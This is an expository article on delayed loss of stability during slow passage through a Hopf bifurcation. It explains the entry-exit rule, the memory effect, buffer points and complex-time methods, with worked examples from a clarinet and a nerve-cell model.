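# Slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation and delayed loss of stability

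## What happens when a parameter is ramped through an oscillation threshold?

Many physical and biological systems rest in a steady state until a control parameter (an outside quantity such as a current, a blowing pressure or a fuel mixture) passes a threshold, and then they oscillate. The usual way to find the threshold is to hold the parameter fixed at successive values and check whether the steady state is stable at each one. In practice, the parameter often changes over time. If it passes slowly through the threshold, the system can stay close to its old steady state well into the range where that state is unstable, then leave abruptly for large oscillations. Mathematicians call this delayed loss of stability, or slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation. According to Neishtadt's *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations* (2026), it occurs in mechanics, laser physics,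 chemistry, epidemiology, ecology, climate models and models of nerve cells.

### Stability when the parameter stands still

A steady state is a condition in which nothing changes, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. Its stability depends on what becomes of a small disturbance. The simplest model of a disturbance that swings back and forth while it grows or shrinks is

z′ = (μ + iω)z

Here z is a complex number, and z′ is its rate of change. The size |z| measures how far the system is from the steady state, and the angle of z gives the phase of the oscillation. The solution is z(t) = z(0)e^((μ+iω)t), so a disturbance circles the steady state at angular frequency ω while its size changes as e^(μt). The number μ + iω is an eigenvalue of the system at the steady state, and its real part μ is the growth rate. Over two units of time, a disturbance shrinks to a little over a third of its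 size if μ = −0.5 and grows by a factor of about 2.7 if μ = +0.5.

A system with n variables has n eigenvalues, and the steady state is stable when all of them have negative real parts. Stability therefore depends on the leading eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part. Complex eigenvalues of a real system come in pairs, μ ± iω. A Hopf bifurcation occurs when one such pair, with ω ≠ 0, crosses from negative to positive real part as the parameter changes, so that disturbances begin to grow as oscillations. The parameter value where this happens, μ = 0 in the model, is called the static threshold because its definition assumes that the parameter is held fixed.

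Above the threshold, oscillations in the linear model grow without limit, but in a real system nonlinear effects determine where the growth leads. In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, onset is gradual because a stable oscillation appears at the threshold with zero amplitude and grows as the square root of the distance past it. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* derives this result from a standard pair of equations. In a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, an unstable oscillation surrounds the steady state below the threshold and shrinks onto it as the parameter rises. Past the threshold, the system has no small oscillation to settle into, so onset is abrupt.

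*Analytical prediction of delayed Hopf bifurcations in a simplified stochastic model* (Bergeot and Vergez, 2022) analyzes a familiar example, the clarinet, in detail. Silence is the steady state, the pressure in the player's mouth is the control parameter, and the note is the oscillation. In the paper's simplest model, which has no acoustic losses, the static threshold is exactly one third of the pressure that would close the reed. Losses raise it somewhat. If the player holds the pressure below the threshold, a small oscillation in the mouthpiece dies away exponentially. If the player holds it above the threshold, the oscillation grows exponentially until the note reaches a constant strength. For a given instrument and lip grip, the growth rate depends only on the mouth pressure (Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues, 2013, *Response of an artificially blown clarinet to different blowing pressure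 profiles*).

### The same threshold with a moving parameter

Suppose the player starts softly and gradually blows harder. In the model, this means μ = μ₀ + εt, where μ₀ is negative and the ramp rate ε is small. This makes the model a slow–fast system, in which some variables (here μ) change much more slowly than others (here z).

A system with a moving parameter can be treated as if the parameter were frozen at each instant, provided the growth rate stays negative and does not approach zero. Under this condition, according to Berglund's (1999) review of such problems, *Dynamic bifurcations*, one solution follows the frozen steady state at a distance proportional to ε, and nearby solutions approach that solution exponentially fast. The approximation is therefore good for the clarinet below its threshold, but it fails at the threshold, where the growth rate passes through zero.

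If the frozen picture still held past that point, a supercritical system would begin to oscillate at μ = 0, and the oscillation would grow gradually from there. The table shows how the model behaves instead when the ramp starts at μ₀ = −0.5 with ε = 0.01 and a disturbance of size 0.001. An extra term, −|z|²z, limits the growth. The last column gives the oscillation that the system would eventually reach if the parameter stopped at that value.

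| Time | μ | Size of the disturbance | Oscillation available at that μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.001 | none |
| 50 | 0 | 0.0000000037 | none |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.000000085 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 0.000011 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 115 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The disturbance shrinks until μ crosses the threshold at time 50. It then grows, but from such a low level that at time 75 it is still less than a ten-millionth, while a system held at the same μ would oscillate with amplitude 0.5. It regains its starting size only at μ = 0.5, when the growth since the threshold has cancelled the decay before it (the entry–exit rule). It grows almost to the full oscillation over the next fifteen units of time. On an ordinary plot, the disturbance looks like a flat line followed by a jump, with nothing visible at the threshold.

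The jump occurs because the oscillation that the disturbance grows into has become large by the time the disturbance reaches it. The growth rate doesn't change suddenly. It rises steadily throughout, and the disturbance grows by as many factors of ten while invisible as that rate implies. Just past the threshold, at μ = 0.01, the oscillation's size would have been 0.1; when the disturbance arrives, it is about 0.8. Hence a supercritical bifurcation, gradual at fixed parameter values, has what Goh, Kaper and Vo (2020), in *Delayed Hopf bifurcation and space-time buffer curves in the Complex Ginzburg-Landau equation*, call a "hard onset" when the parameter is moving. Some engineers have designed feedback controls that make a bifurcation supercritical to keep the oscillations small once the steady state is lost. Berglund points out that a slow ramp removes that protection, because the jump still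 occurs.

The delay is how far the parameter has moved past the static threshold when the jump occurs. Bergeot and colleagues warn readers that, despite its name, it is a distance in the parameter, not a time. Dividing this distance by the ramp rate gives the elapsed time. *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (2023) calls that interval "borrowed time", because the old state is no longer stable but reversing the ramp can still prevent the jump.

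Authors also differ over where the delay ends. Bergeot and Vergez place the end where the disturbance regains its initial size, at μ = 0.5 in the table. Neishtadt places it where the system leaves a small neighbourhood of the steady state, which here would be nearer 0.6. The two values converge as the ramp gets slower.

Ramping the parameter more slowly does not make oscillations appear closer to the threshold, at least in a system without noise. Neishtadt's definition requires the system to stay near the unstable state for a time of order 1/ε, during which the parameter moves by an amount that does not shrink with ε. Halving the ramp rate in the table doubles the time the disturbance takes to regain its starting size, but it still does so at μ = 0.5.

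In Bergeot and Vergez's model of a loss-free clarinet, if the player raises the pressure from almost zero, the disturbance regains its initial size only when the pressure is high enough to close the reed, so the instrument never plays. Real clarinets do play, and turbulence in their airflow creates noise that keeps the disturbance from becoming so small, which shortens the delay.

### Hysteresis and slow recovery

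Two other effects also make a system change state later than expected, and it is easy to take either of them for the delay.

Hysteresis occurs when a system has two stable states at the same fixed parameter value, so that the state it occupies depends on the direction from which the parameter came. Berglund's example is the equation x′ = x − x³ + λ, which has two stable steady states whenever λ lies between about −0.38 and 0.38. As λ sweeps up and down, x traces a loop. Slower sweeps shrink the loop towards a fixed area greater than zero, because both stable states exist even when λ is held constant. During a delay, by contrast, the system follows an unstable state.

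Stopping the ramp distinguishes hysteresis from delayed loss of stability. A system on one branch of a hysteresis loop stays where it is, whereas in the delayed case the disturbance keeps growing, though its growth rate is now constant. If the ramp in the table stopped at time 75, the oscillation would still be certain to arrive, but about sixty time units after the stop, which is later than if the ramp had continued. Bergeot and colleagues ran interrupted ramps of this kind on a real clarinet mouthpiece. A system with a subcritical Hopf bifurcation can have both hysteresis at fixed parameter values and a delay when the parameter moves.

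Critical slowing down, the slow recovery from disturbances near a threshold, is a separate effect that does not require a ramp. A disturbance takes about 1/|μ| to die away, which grows without bound as μ approaches zero. Recovery is therefore slow even when the parameter is held fixed just below the threshold. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) reports this effect in a laser near the point where it begins to emit light, and treats it as a possible indicator of an approaching bifurcation.

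Researchers do not always distinguish between these effects. In a study of a semiconductor laser, Lippi, Mandel and colleagues (2004) describe a "dynamical hysteresis" that slow sweeping cannot remove, and they attribute it to critical slowing down. The label is understandable, since the laser switches at different points on the way up and on the way down. But slow recovery near the threshold accounts for little of the delay in the model above. The disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 160,000 as μ climbs from −0.5 to −0.1, where recovery is still fairly quick, but by a factor of less than two from −0.1 to 0. Nearly all the shrinkage that later growth must reverse therefore happens well before the threshold.

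### Early history

Neishtadt traces the theory to Lev Pontryagin's school in Moscow. Shishkova (1973), in *Examination of a system of differential equations with a small parameter*, studied an example in which the steady state itself drifts as the parameter changes. Pontryagin presented the note, four pages from the Steklov Mathematical Institute, to the Soviet Academy's journal. Shishkova let time take complex values, a method that became the main tool of the field.

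Neishtadt turned the example into a general theory in the 1980s, mainly in the two parts of *Prolongation of the loss of stability in the case of dynamic bifurcations* (1987 and 1988). The central result is that the delay must occur in analytic systems, meaning those whose equations have convergent power series. The delay is not guaranteed in systems that are merely smooth, even infinitely differentiable ones, and Neishtadt found some that lose stability with no lasting delay.

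Western applied mathematicians came to the problem independently. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel published their analysis of slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation in 1989, using a model of a nerve cell under a slowly rising current as their example, and learned of Neishtadt's work only as the paper was going to press. Shishkova's example is still studied. Goh and colleagues call it the "Shishkova equation" and write it as the model above with a limiting cubic term and a small additional push. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers, lists a 2026 article on it by Engler, Kaper, Kaper and Vo.

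## How far past the threshold does the system stay near its old state?

The ramp in the table above started at μ = −0.5, and the disturbance regained its starting size at μ = 0.5, exactly as far above the threshold as the ramp started below it. A short calculation shows why the two distances are equal and why the ramp rate has no effect on this.

### The rule in the linear model

In the model z′ = (μ + iω)z, with μ = μ₀ + εt, only μ affects the size of the disturbance:

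d|z|/dt = μ|z|

Dividing both sides by |z| gives

d(ln |z|)/dt = μ

The growth rate is thus the slope of the logarithm of the disturbance. The logarithm falls while μ is negative, is level for an instant at the threshold, and then climbs. Since μ itself moves at speed ε, crossing a small interval dμ takes a time dμ/ε, and the equation becomes

d(ln |z|)/dμ = μ/ε

Integrating from the start of the ramp gives ln |z| − ln |z₀| = (μ² − μ₀²)/2ε, or

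|z| = |z₀| exp[(μ² − μ₀²)/2ε]

The exponent is zero at the start of the ramp, where μ = μ₀, and again at μ = −μ₀, which is as far above the threshold as the start was below it. Between these two values the exponent is negative, so the disturbance is smaller than it was at the start. It is smallest at the threshold, where it is exp(−μ₀²/2ε) times its initial size.

A graph of μ against time shows the symmetry. The graph is a straight line that crosses zero at the threshold. The line and the time axis enclose one triangle before the crossing and another after it. The first triangle's area is the total decay, and the second's is the total growth so far. The areas are equal when the triangles have the same height.

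With μ₀ = −0.5 and ε = 0.001, a ramp ten times slower than the one in the table, the system reaches the threshold at time 500. The exponent is then −0.25/0.002 = −125, so the disturbance has shrunk to e^−125, or about 5 × 10^−55, of its starting size. Noise in a real system, or rounding error in a computer, would normally swamp anything so small. Without them, the disturbance is still only 3 × 10^−20 of its starting size at μ = 0.4. It grows to 0.7% of its starting size at μ = 0.49, returns to its starting size at μ = 0.5 and is about 156 times larger than that at μ = 0.51. The jump therefore comes near μ = 0.5, and nearly all of the visible change happens while μ rises by a few hundredths.

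The next table repeats the calculation for three ramp rates, all starting at μ₀ = −0.5.

| Ramp rate ε | Time taken to reach the threshold | Smallest size, as a fraction of the start | μ at which the starting size returns | μ at which the disturbance is 1,000 times its starting size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 4 × 10^−6 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 5 × 10^−55 | 0.5 | 0.514 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1 × 10^−543 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

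A slower ramp does not necessarily bring the jump forward, because it gives the disturbance more time to shrink before the threshold as well as more time to grow past it, by the same factor. In the formula, ε divides the whole exponent, so it changes how deep the dip is but not where the exponent returns to zero. A slower ramp also makes the jump sharper, and the last column approaches 0.5 as ε falls.

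### The general rule

Growth rates seldom rise in a straight line, and ramps seldom run at a constant speed. Let p be the control parameter, μ(p) the growth rate when the parameter is at p, and εg(p) the speed at which p moves. Crossing a small interval dp takes a time dp/εg(p), during which the logarithm of the disturbance changes by μ(p)dp/εg(p). The disturbance is back at its starting size when these changes add up to nothing:

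∫ μ(p)/g(p) dp = 0, taken from the start of the ramp to the exit

*The entry-exit function and nilpotent corrections in multidimensional slow-fast systems* (Borsotti, 2026) gives this form for a system with one fast variable. As in the linear model, ε is only a factor in front of the integral and drops out. If g is constant, the condition is that the integral of the growth rate from start to exit is zero.

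A change in ramp speed at the threshold changes the delay because the disturbance decays and grows over time. If a ramp from μ = −0.5 doubles its speed as it crosses the threshold, the disturbance has half as long to grow over each stretch of the parameter, so it regains its starting size at μ = 0.71 instead of 0.5.

The rule is exact only in the limit of very slow ramps. Borsotti solves an example in which the growth rate is y + ε instead of the simple model's y. The solution is exp[y − y₀ + (y² − y₀²)/2ε], and the exact exit is −y₀ − 2ε. For a start at −0.5 with ε = 0.001, the exact exit is 0.498, while the rule gives 0.5. An error of order ε is normal for systems of this kind.

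*The entry-exit function and geometric singular perturbation theory* (De Maesschalck and Schecter, 2015) lists "entry-exit" and "way in-way out" as names for the function that maps a starting point to an exit point, and "Pontryagin delay" and "bifurcation delay" as names for the delayed loss of stability.

Berglund (1999), in *Control of Dynamic Hopf Bifurcations*, calls the function Π and shows that its slope at the threshold is −1. For starts not far below the threshold, the exit is therefore always close to the mirror image of the start, whatever the shape of the growth rate, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. For starts further out, the curvature of the growth rate shifts the exit. If p is the distance from the threshold and the growth rate is sp + qp², a ramp that starts at −d has its exit near d − 2qd²/(3s). The delay is therefore longer than d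 when the growth rate levels off as the parameter rises (negative q).

So far the argument has used a linear equation, and real systems are nonlinear. Benoît (2009), in *Bifurcation delay*, shows why this hardly matters until the end. The proof assumes that the system has one solution which stays near the steady state on both sides of the threshold. Mathematicians call a solution that follows an unstable state in this way a canard. It then measures the distance r between that solution and any other, and rewrites it as

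r = exp(ρ/ε)

This change of variable magnifies very small distances. At ε = 0.001, a disturbance of 10^−55 becomes ρ ≈ −0.127. The rate of change of ρ in slow time εt equals the growth rate, plus terms of order ε, plus nonlinear terms multiplied by exp(ρ/ε). While ρ is clearly negative, this exponential factor is so small that the nonlinear terms have no practical effect, and ρ is essentially the integral of the growth rate. It starts near zero, falls until the threshold, and then rises. When it returns to zero, r is no longer small, the nonlinear terms matter again, and the solution leaves the old state. The nonlinear terms therefore have little influence on when the jump comes, although they shape the oscillation that follows.

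For systems with many variables, Neishtadt states the rule using a complex phase Ψ, the integral of the leading eigenvalue over slow time. Its imaginary part tracks the disturbance's rotation, and its real part tracks the disturbance's size. The real part falls until the threshold and then rises, and the exit comes when it returns to its starting value. In Berglund's version of the theorem, the solution stays close to the steady state until just before the predicted exit or until the buffer point, whichever comes first.

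### A nerve cell under a rising current

Baer, Erneux and Rinzel used the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell. It has two variables. One, v, stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the other, w, is a slower recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The control parameter is the current I applied to the cell:

v′ = −v(v − a)(v − 1) − w + I

w′ = b(v − γw)

I = I₀ + εt

They set a = 0.2, b = 0.05, γ = 0.4 and ε = 5 × 10^−4. Because b is small, the recovery variable changes slowly compared with the voltage.

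When the current is constant, the steady state has w = v/γ. Small disturbances around it grow at a rate equal to half the sum of the diagonal terms of the linearised equations, which for these values is −(3v² − 2.4v + 0.22)/2. This rate is zero at v ≈ 0.106, where the current is 0.273, the static threshold. A cell whose current is held just above this threshold fires repeatedly, with a period of about 28 time units.

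Baer, Erneux and Rinzel started the current at 0.05, where the cell is at rest, and raised it steadily. The oscillations appeared at 0.490, far above the threshold of 0.273. The start was 0.223 below the threshold, so the mirror-image form of the rule puts the exit 0.223 above it, at about 0.496. The current crossed the threshold after about 446 time units, and the oscillations appeared about 434 units later. A cell held a little above the threshold would complete about fifteen cycles during that delay.

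This model differs from z′ = (μ + iω)z in an important respect: the steady state moves. As the current rises from 0.05 to 0.49, the resting voltage climbs from about 0.02 to about 0.2, so the system has to keep up with a moving target. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel handled this in two stages. They first constructed a solution that follows the moving steady state at a small distance, as a series in powers of ε. They then studied how a small disturbance around that solution develops, using the WKB method, named after the physicists Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin. The method suits linear equations whose coefficients change slowly. It looks for a disturbance of the form

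A(I) exp[(1/ε) ∫ λ(I) dI]

where the integral runs from the starting current to the present one. Substituting this form into the equations and collecting the largest terms shows that λ(I) must be an eigenvalue of the system frozen at the current I. The next largest terms fix the amplitude A(I), which changes only gradually. Everything dramatic is therefore in the exponent. Its real part, divided by a small ε, soon becomes a large negative number and makes the disturbance negligible. It then turns at the static threshold, and the disturbance becomes noticeable again when the real part is back at zero.

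The agreement between 0.490 and 0.496 makes the mirror-image rule look slightly more accurate than it is. The rule assumes that the growth rate rises linearly, but in this model it levels off. It is −0.088 at the start but only +0.069 at a current of 0.496. Integrating the actual growth rate gives an exit at 0.516. The observed onset is 0.026 below that, which is not a concern at this ramp rate. The disturbance shrinks only to about 6 × 10^−9 of its initial size before the threshold, and near the exit a tenfold difference in its size moves the onset by about 0.016. The gap of 0.026 therefore corresponds to a factor of about forty in size, which could come from the size of the initial disturbance or from how large an oscillation must be to count as an onset. Both would matter less with a much slower ramp.

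### The memory effect

The static threshold depends only on the system, but in a noiseless ramp the onset of oscillation also depends on where the ramp started. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel call this the memory effect. For the nerve model, raising the starting current from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the exit current given by the integral from 0.516 to about 0.40. Two experimenters who ramp identical cells at the same speed from different starting currents would record different onsets, both well above the static threshold.

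The starting point of the ramp matters because it sets how long the disturbance has to decay before the threshold. If two ramps cross the threshold at the same speed, the one that started earlier arrives with a smaller disturbance, which must then grow more before the system leaves its old state. Beyond a certain point, starting earlier does not lengthen the delay, because the jump then comes at the buffer point wherever the ramp started. Noise can also erase the dependence on the starting point.

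Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found a sawtooth pattern in the onset values, caused by the phase of the oscillation. The voltage oscillates as the disturbance grows, so it can first pass a chosen level only near the top of a swing. A slight change in the ramp shifts the timing of the swings. The recorded onset moves with one swing until the previous swing is tall enough to reach the level, then jumps back by nearly a whole cycle. Near the exit, a cycle takes about thirty time units, during which the current rises by 0.015, so the teeth can be about 0.015 high. The disturbance grows roughly eightfold per cycle, so a swing that just misses the level is followed by one that passes it easily. The entry–exit rule accounts only for the size of the disturbance, so it gives the trend through the teeth rather than the individual values.

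### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if the disturbance decays substantially before the threshold. The amount of decay depends on μ₀²/2ε, so a start is too close when |μ₀| is not much larger than √ε. Suppose ε is again 0.001, but the ramp starts at μ₀ = −0.05 with a disturbance of 0.001. The disturbance shrinks only by a factor of 3.5 and returns to 0.001 at μ = 0.05, as the formula predicts, but it is still far too small to notice. It reaches 0.1 only at μ = 0.11, more than twice as far past the threshold as the rule predicts. If the ramp starts exactly at the threshold, the rule predicts no delay, but the same disturbance still reaches 0.1 only at μ = 0.096. For such short ramps, most of the delay is the time a small disturbance ordinarily takes to grow. Berglund's theorem accounts for this because it holds for a fixed start once ε is small enough for that start, so a start nearer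 the threshold may need a slower ramp.

Baer, Erneux and Rinzel also found that the onset can instead come early when the oscillations at the threshold are very slow.

Other failures come from integrating the wrong growth rate. A system with several variables has several modes, which are independent patterns of disturbance, each with its own eigenvalue. In one of Borsotti's examples, two groups of modes have growth rates y and 2y + 0.25, and the ramp starts at y = −1. The first group alone would give an exit at y = 1. The second decays much faster at first, so it is a negligible part of the disturbance for a long time. But it becomes unstable sooner and then grows faster, overtaking the first group at y = 0.5 and ending the delay at y = 0.75. The remedy is to calculate the exit for each mode present in the disturbance and take the earliest.

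Borsotti finds a smaller correction when modes share both an eigenvalue and a direction. One component then drives another throughout the ramp, which multiplies the disturbance by an extra factor that cannot be seen from the eigenvalues. The exit moves earlier by an amount of order ε log(1/ε). For a start at −0.5 with ε = 0.001, the exit is at about 0.484 instead of 0.498. The correction vanishes as the ramp slows, but more slowly than the usual error.

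Taking the earliest exit is safe only if the modes do not mix. Kaklamanos, Kuehn and colleagues (2022), in *Entry-exit functions in fast-slow systems with intersecting eigenvalues*, give an example in which a very weak link between two variables changes the answer:

x′ = ε, z₁′ = xz₁ − εz₂, z₂′ = xz₁ − z₂

For small ε the eigenvalues are close to x and −1, and they cross at x = −1. The system starts at x = −2. Without the term −εz₂, z₁ decays and then grows at the rate x, and the exit is at x = 2, as the mirror image predicts. With that term, z₂ continually contributes a little to z₁. Before the crossing, z₂ decays more slowly than z₁ would alone, so this contribution keeps z₁ from shrinking as far. The total decay before the threshold is 1.5 instead of 2, with 1 between x = −2 and x = −1 and ½ between x = −1 and x = 0. The growth past the threshold is x²/2, which offsets this decay at x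 = √3, about 1.732. A simulation with ε = 0.01 gave an exit at 1.718.

The leading eigenvalue in this example is always real, so the instability is not a Hopf bifurcation. But the same rule applies to any ramp on which one eigenvalue replaces another as the leading one. If the modes are coupled, even by a term as small as ε, the integral must use the growth rate of the leading eigenvalue at each moment.

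A related difficulty can arise beyond a Hopf bifurcation, because the eigenvalues must be complex at the threshold but can become real later. Benoît studies the case in which the pair meets at some value b beyond the threshold and splits into two real, positive eigenvalues. Up to b, a disturbance spirals away from the steady state. After b, it moves straight out, at one of two growth rates depending on its direction. In the main example, the eigenvalues are t ± √(t − b), where t is the control parameter and the threshold is at t = 0. The growth rate is t as long as they are complex.

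The single equation of the entry–exit rule then becomes two inequalities. Benoît proves that if some solution stays near the steady state throughout, then at the exit the integral taken with the smaller eigenvalue is at most zero and the integral taken with the larger one is at least zero. With b = 0.3 and a start at −0.35, the exit can lie anywhere from about 0.336 to 0.431. The exit now depends on the direction of the disturbance at b as well as on the start.

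In most systems the delay may be even shorter. Benoît conjectures that when a ramp starts early enough for the ordinary rule to put the exit beyond b, the solution generally leaves at b. The evidence is a simulation with b = 0.3 and a small constant push added to the equations. The solution had followed the steady state from far below the threshold and left it at 0.3, although the buffer point calculated from the growth alone was 0.346. Other numerical methods and step sizes gave very similar results. Neishtadt lists two typical obstacles to extending the theory, two eigenvalues becoming equal and an eigenvalue becoming zero. The 2026 theorem covers only the zero eigenvalue.

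## Why does the delay survive a moving steady state, and what limits it?

In the model z′ = (μ + iω)z, the steady state stays at z = 0 for the whole ramp, so the disturbance can shrink without limit. At a ramp rate of ε = 0.001, it has shrunk to about 10^−55 of its starting size by the time it reaches the threshold. Most real steady states move as the parameter changes, as the resting voltage of the nerve cell does when the current rises. A system following a moving steady state lags behind it by an amount proportional to the ramp rate, so at the same ε it crosses the threshold roughly 0.001 away from the steady state.

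The nerve cell's oscillations still appeared far past the threshold despite the lag. If the lag grew like an ordinary disturbance, the delay would vanish as the ramp slowed. A disturbance of size ε at the threshold reaches 0.1 by μ = 0.096 when ε = 0.001, and by μ = 0.014 when ε = 0.00001. Berglund finds it remarkable that the delay survives here, because it does not survive at a pitchfork bifurcation, where stability is lost without oscillation.

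### Why the lag does not grow

Let z measure the distance from the steady state's current position. If the steady state moves left while the system stands still, z moves right, so the motion enters the equation for z as a small push. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* works through a case in which the steady state moves in a straight line at speed ε. For an oscillation of angular frequency ω₀, and without the nonlinear terms, the equation is

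z′ = (μ + iω₀)z + ε, with μ′ = ε

Without rotation (ω₀ = 0), the push would add up near the threshold, where μ is close to zero, and z would grow by about ε per unit of time. With rotation, the push keeps its direction while the disturbance turns, so it drives the disturbance outwards for half of each cycle and back inwards for the other half. Its only lasting effect is to shift the point the disturbance circles from 0 to about −ε/(μ + iω₀), and this shift is the lag. The lag stays small at the threshold, where its size is ε/ω₀, because the denominator is not zero there.

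The distance between a solution and the lagging solution shrinks before the threshold and grows after it. Both solutions receive the same push, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference obeys the original equation z′ = (μ + iω₀)z. The entry–exit rule therefore applies to this difference.

This argument assumes that a single lagging solution stays near the steady state on both sides of the threshold. The expression −ε/(μ + iω₀) is only the first term of a series in powers of ε that does not converge. With ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, its terms at the threshold have sizes 0.02, 0.0008, 0.0001 and so on, falling to about 10^−7 at the thirteenth. After the fourteenth, they grow without limit. The series therefore approximates the lagging solution to within about a millionth at best.

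Solving the equation exactly shows what the series misses. Write Φ(μ) = (μ + iω₀)²/2. Every solution then has the form

z(μ) = exp[Φ(μ)/ε] ∫ exp[−Φ(s)/ε] ds

with the integral running up to μ from some starting point, which may be complex or infinite. Starting the integral at −∞ gives a solution that stays near the steady state for all negative μ. Starting it at +∞ gives a solution that stays near the steady state for all positive μ. They are different solutions. Their difference is exp[Φ(μ)/ε] times the integral over the whole real line, which equals √(2πε), so the gap between them has size

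√(2πε) exp[(μ² − ω₀²)/2ε]

With ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the gap at the threshold is about 9 × 10^−7, roughly the smallest the series can resolve. At ε = 0.001 the gap is 4 × 10^−56, although the lag is 0.002. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* describes the resulting limit on the delay as hidden in exponentially small terms, and warns against relying on series expansions near such bifurcations.

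### The buffer point

A system that settled long before the threshold follows the solution that stays close to the moving steady state on the stable side. When the system crosses the threshold, only a tiny gap separates it from the solution that stays close on the unstable side, but that gap then grows like any other disturbance. The formula, which does not contain the starting value of the ramp, gives a gap of √(2πε) at μ = ω₀. The system leaves the steady state soon afterwards.

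The system's own initial disturbance still follows the entry–exit rule, returning to its starting size when the parameter reaches the mirror image of its starting value. The solution exits when either this disturbance or the gap becomes large. The table shows the outcome for ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, with an initial disturbance of 0.1 and an exit at distance 0.1.

| Start of the ramp | μ at which the initial disturbance alone returns to 0.1 | μ at which the gap alone reaches 0.1 | Exit |
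|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5005 | 0.3 |
| −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5005 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

The limiting value ω₀ is the buffer point. The memory effect occurs only for ramps that start between −ω₀ and the threshold. Any ramp that starts earlier leads to a jump near +ω₀, however long the system had to settle. Neishtadt credits this view of the buffer point as a tiny mismatch between two solutions to F. and M. Diener's 1991 work on maximal delay.

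The buffer point hardly depends on how fast the steady state moves. If the push in the example were a million times weaker, the gap would be a million times smaller, but it would still grow to 0.1 by μ = 0.527. The delay can be made arbitrarily long only if there is no push, as in the linear model. A stationary steady state is therefore a misleading example, because any ordinary movement, however slight, limits the delay.

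A few solutions do get past the buffer point. Benoît shows that a solution can leave later than +ω₀ only if it came close to the steady state at −ω₀, neither before nor after. This is because the solution that stays close on the unstable side, when traced backwards, moves away from the steady state at −ω₀. To remain close until μ = 0.6 in the example, a system at μ = −0.5 would have to match that solution to within about one part in 10^24.

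The maximum delay depends on how fast the system oscillates relative to how steeply its growth rate rises. If the growth rate increases by s for each unit of the control parameter, and the oscillation frequency at the static threshold is ω₀, the buffer point lies ω₀/s past that threshold. The maximum delay therefore shrinks as the oscillations slow, and approaches zero as ω₀ does. This fits the early onsets that Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found when the oscillations at the threshold were very slow.

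### Time with an imaginary part

Few systems can be solved exactly, so the general theory needs another way to show that the pushes cancel. Shishkova let time take complex values. Complex time has no physical meaning here, but it is useful because an analytic equation (one given by convergent power series) and its solutions still make sense when the variables are complex.

Suppose one wants the solution at μ = 0.3, given its value at μ = −0.3. One can follow the solution along the real axis, or along a path that leaves the axis, passes through complex values of μ and returns to the axis at 0.3. Both paths give the same answer if the solution has no singularity between them, such as a point where it becomes infinite. One can then choose the path on which the solution is easiest to control.

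Apart from a constant factor, the size of a disturbance at a complex value of μ is exp(R/ε), where

R = Re (μ + iω₀)²/2 = ½[(Re μ)² − (Im μ + ω₀)²]

Benoît, using a theory by J. L. Callot, treats R as the height of a landscape, or relief, over the complex plane. A disturbance grows along a path where R increases and shrinks where R decreases. Along the real axis, R falls to a minimum at the threshold and then rises.

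The climb makes the solution hard to estimate along the real route. At ε = 0.001, a push received on the valley floor, at μ = 0, is 3 × 10^19 times larger by μ = 0.3. The rotation makes the pushes nearly cancel, but an estimate that uses only their sizes misses this and is far too large. On a level route, each push keeps its original size, so the pushes contribute at most order ε and the solution must still be close to the steady state when the route returns to the real axis. The real route leads to the same value, so a system moving through real time is equally close to the steady state at that point.

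Neishtadt calls these level routes "iso-expanding", a name suggested by the mathematician Carles Simó. Along such a route, the product of the eigenvalue and the direction of travel is purely imaginary, so the disturbance rotates without growing or shrinking. Each route leaves the real axis at an entry time and returns at the matching exit time, so the family of routes depicts the entry–exit rule.

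### Shishkova's example

Goh and colleagues write Shishkova's equation as

ε dz/dμ = (μ + iω₀)z − (1 + iα)|z|²z + εh(μ)

where α is a real constant and h(μ) is the push, which may now vary with the parameter. As they note, the linear part determines the buffer point to leading order.

For an entry at −d, with d smaller than ω₀, the level route is an arc of a hyperbola that dips below the real axis and returns to it at +d. Earlier entries give deeper arcs. With ω₀ = 0.5, the arc dips to −0.1i for an entry at −0.3, to −0.2i for −0.4, and to −0.4i for −0.49.

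The arc from −0.5 reaches −0.5i, where the eigenvalue μ + iω₀ is zero. This point is a saddle of the landscape, with higher ground to the left and right and lower ground above and below. Two level lines, Im μ = ±Re μ − ω₀, cross there at right angles and meet the real axis at −ω₀ and +ω₀. These are the Stokes lines of the problem, although Neishtadt notes that other authors call them anti-Stokes lines.

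If the entry is earlier than −ω₀, its level curve bends away and never reaches the right-hand side of the plane. The solution can still get across because it starts higher than the pass. It can descend to the pass and then follow the Stokes line at constant height to +ω₀. Every point of the real axis beyond +ω₀ is higher than the pass, so the solution has to climb to go further. On that climb, the pushes received near the pass grow large enough to drive the solution away from the steady state. The eigenvalue's zero at −iω₀ therefore sets the largest delay on the real axis, even though no real ramp reaches that point.

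The value of the push at that complex point also matters. Goh and colleagues require h(−iω₀) to be nonzero because it sets the leading size of the gap. For example, the push h(μ) = μ + iω₀ is nonzero for all real μ, including at the threshold, but vanishes at −iω₀. The linear equation then has the exact solution z = −ε for every μ, so there is no gap and no buffer point. A real system is unlikely to have a push that vanishes exactly at −iω₀.

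In a real system with two fast variables, complex eigenvalues come in pairs, so a second disturbance has eigenvalue μ − iω₀. Its level routes lie above the real axis and mirror the first set. The nonlinear terms couple the two disturbances, so following one route isn't enough. In the version of Callot's theorem that Benoît applies, the solution stays close to the steady state throughout a region of complex time if two descending routes, one on each relief, lead from the entry to every point in the region.

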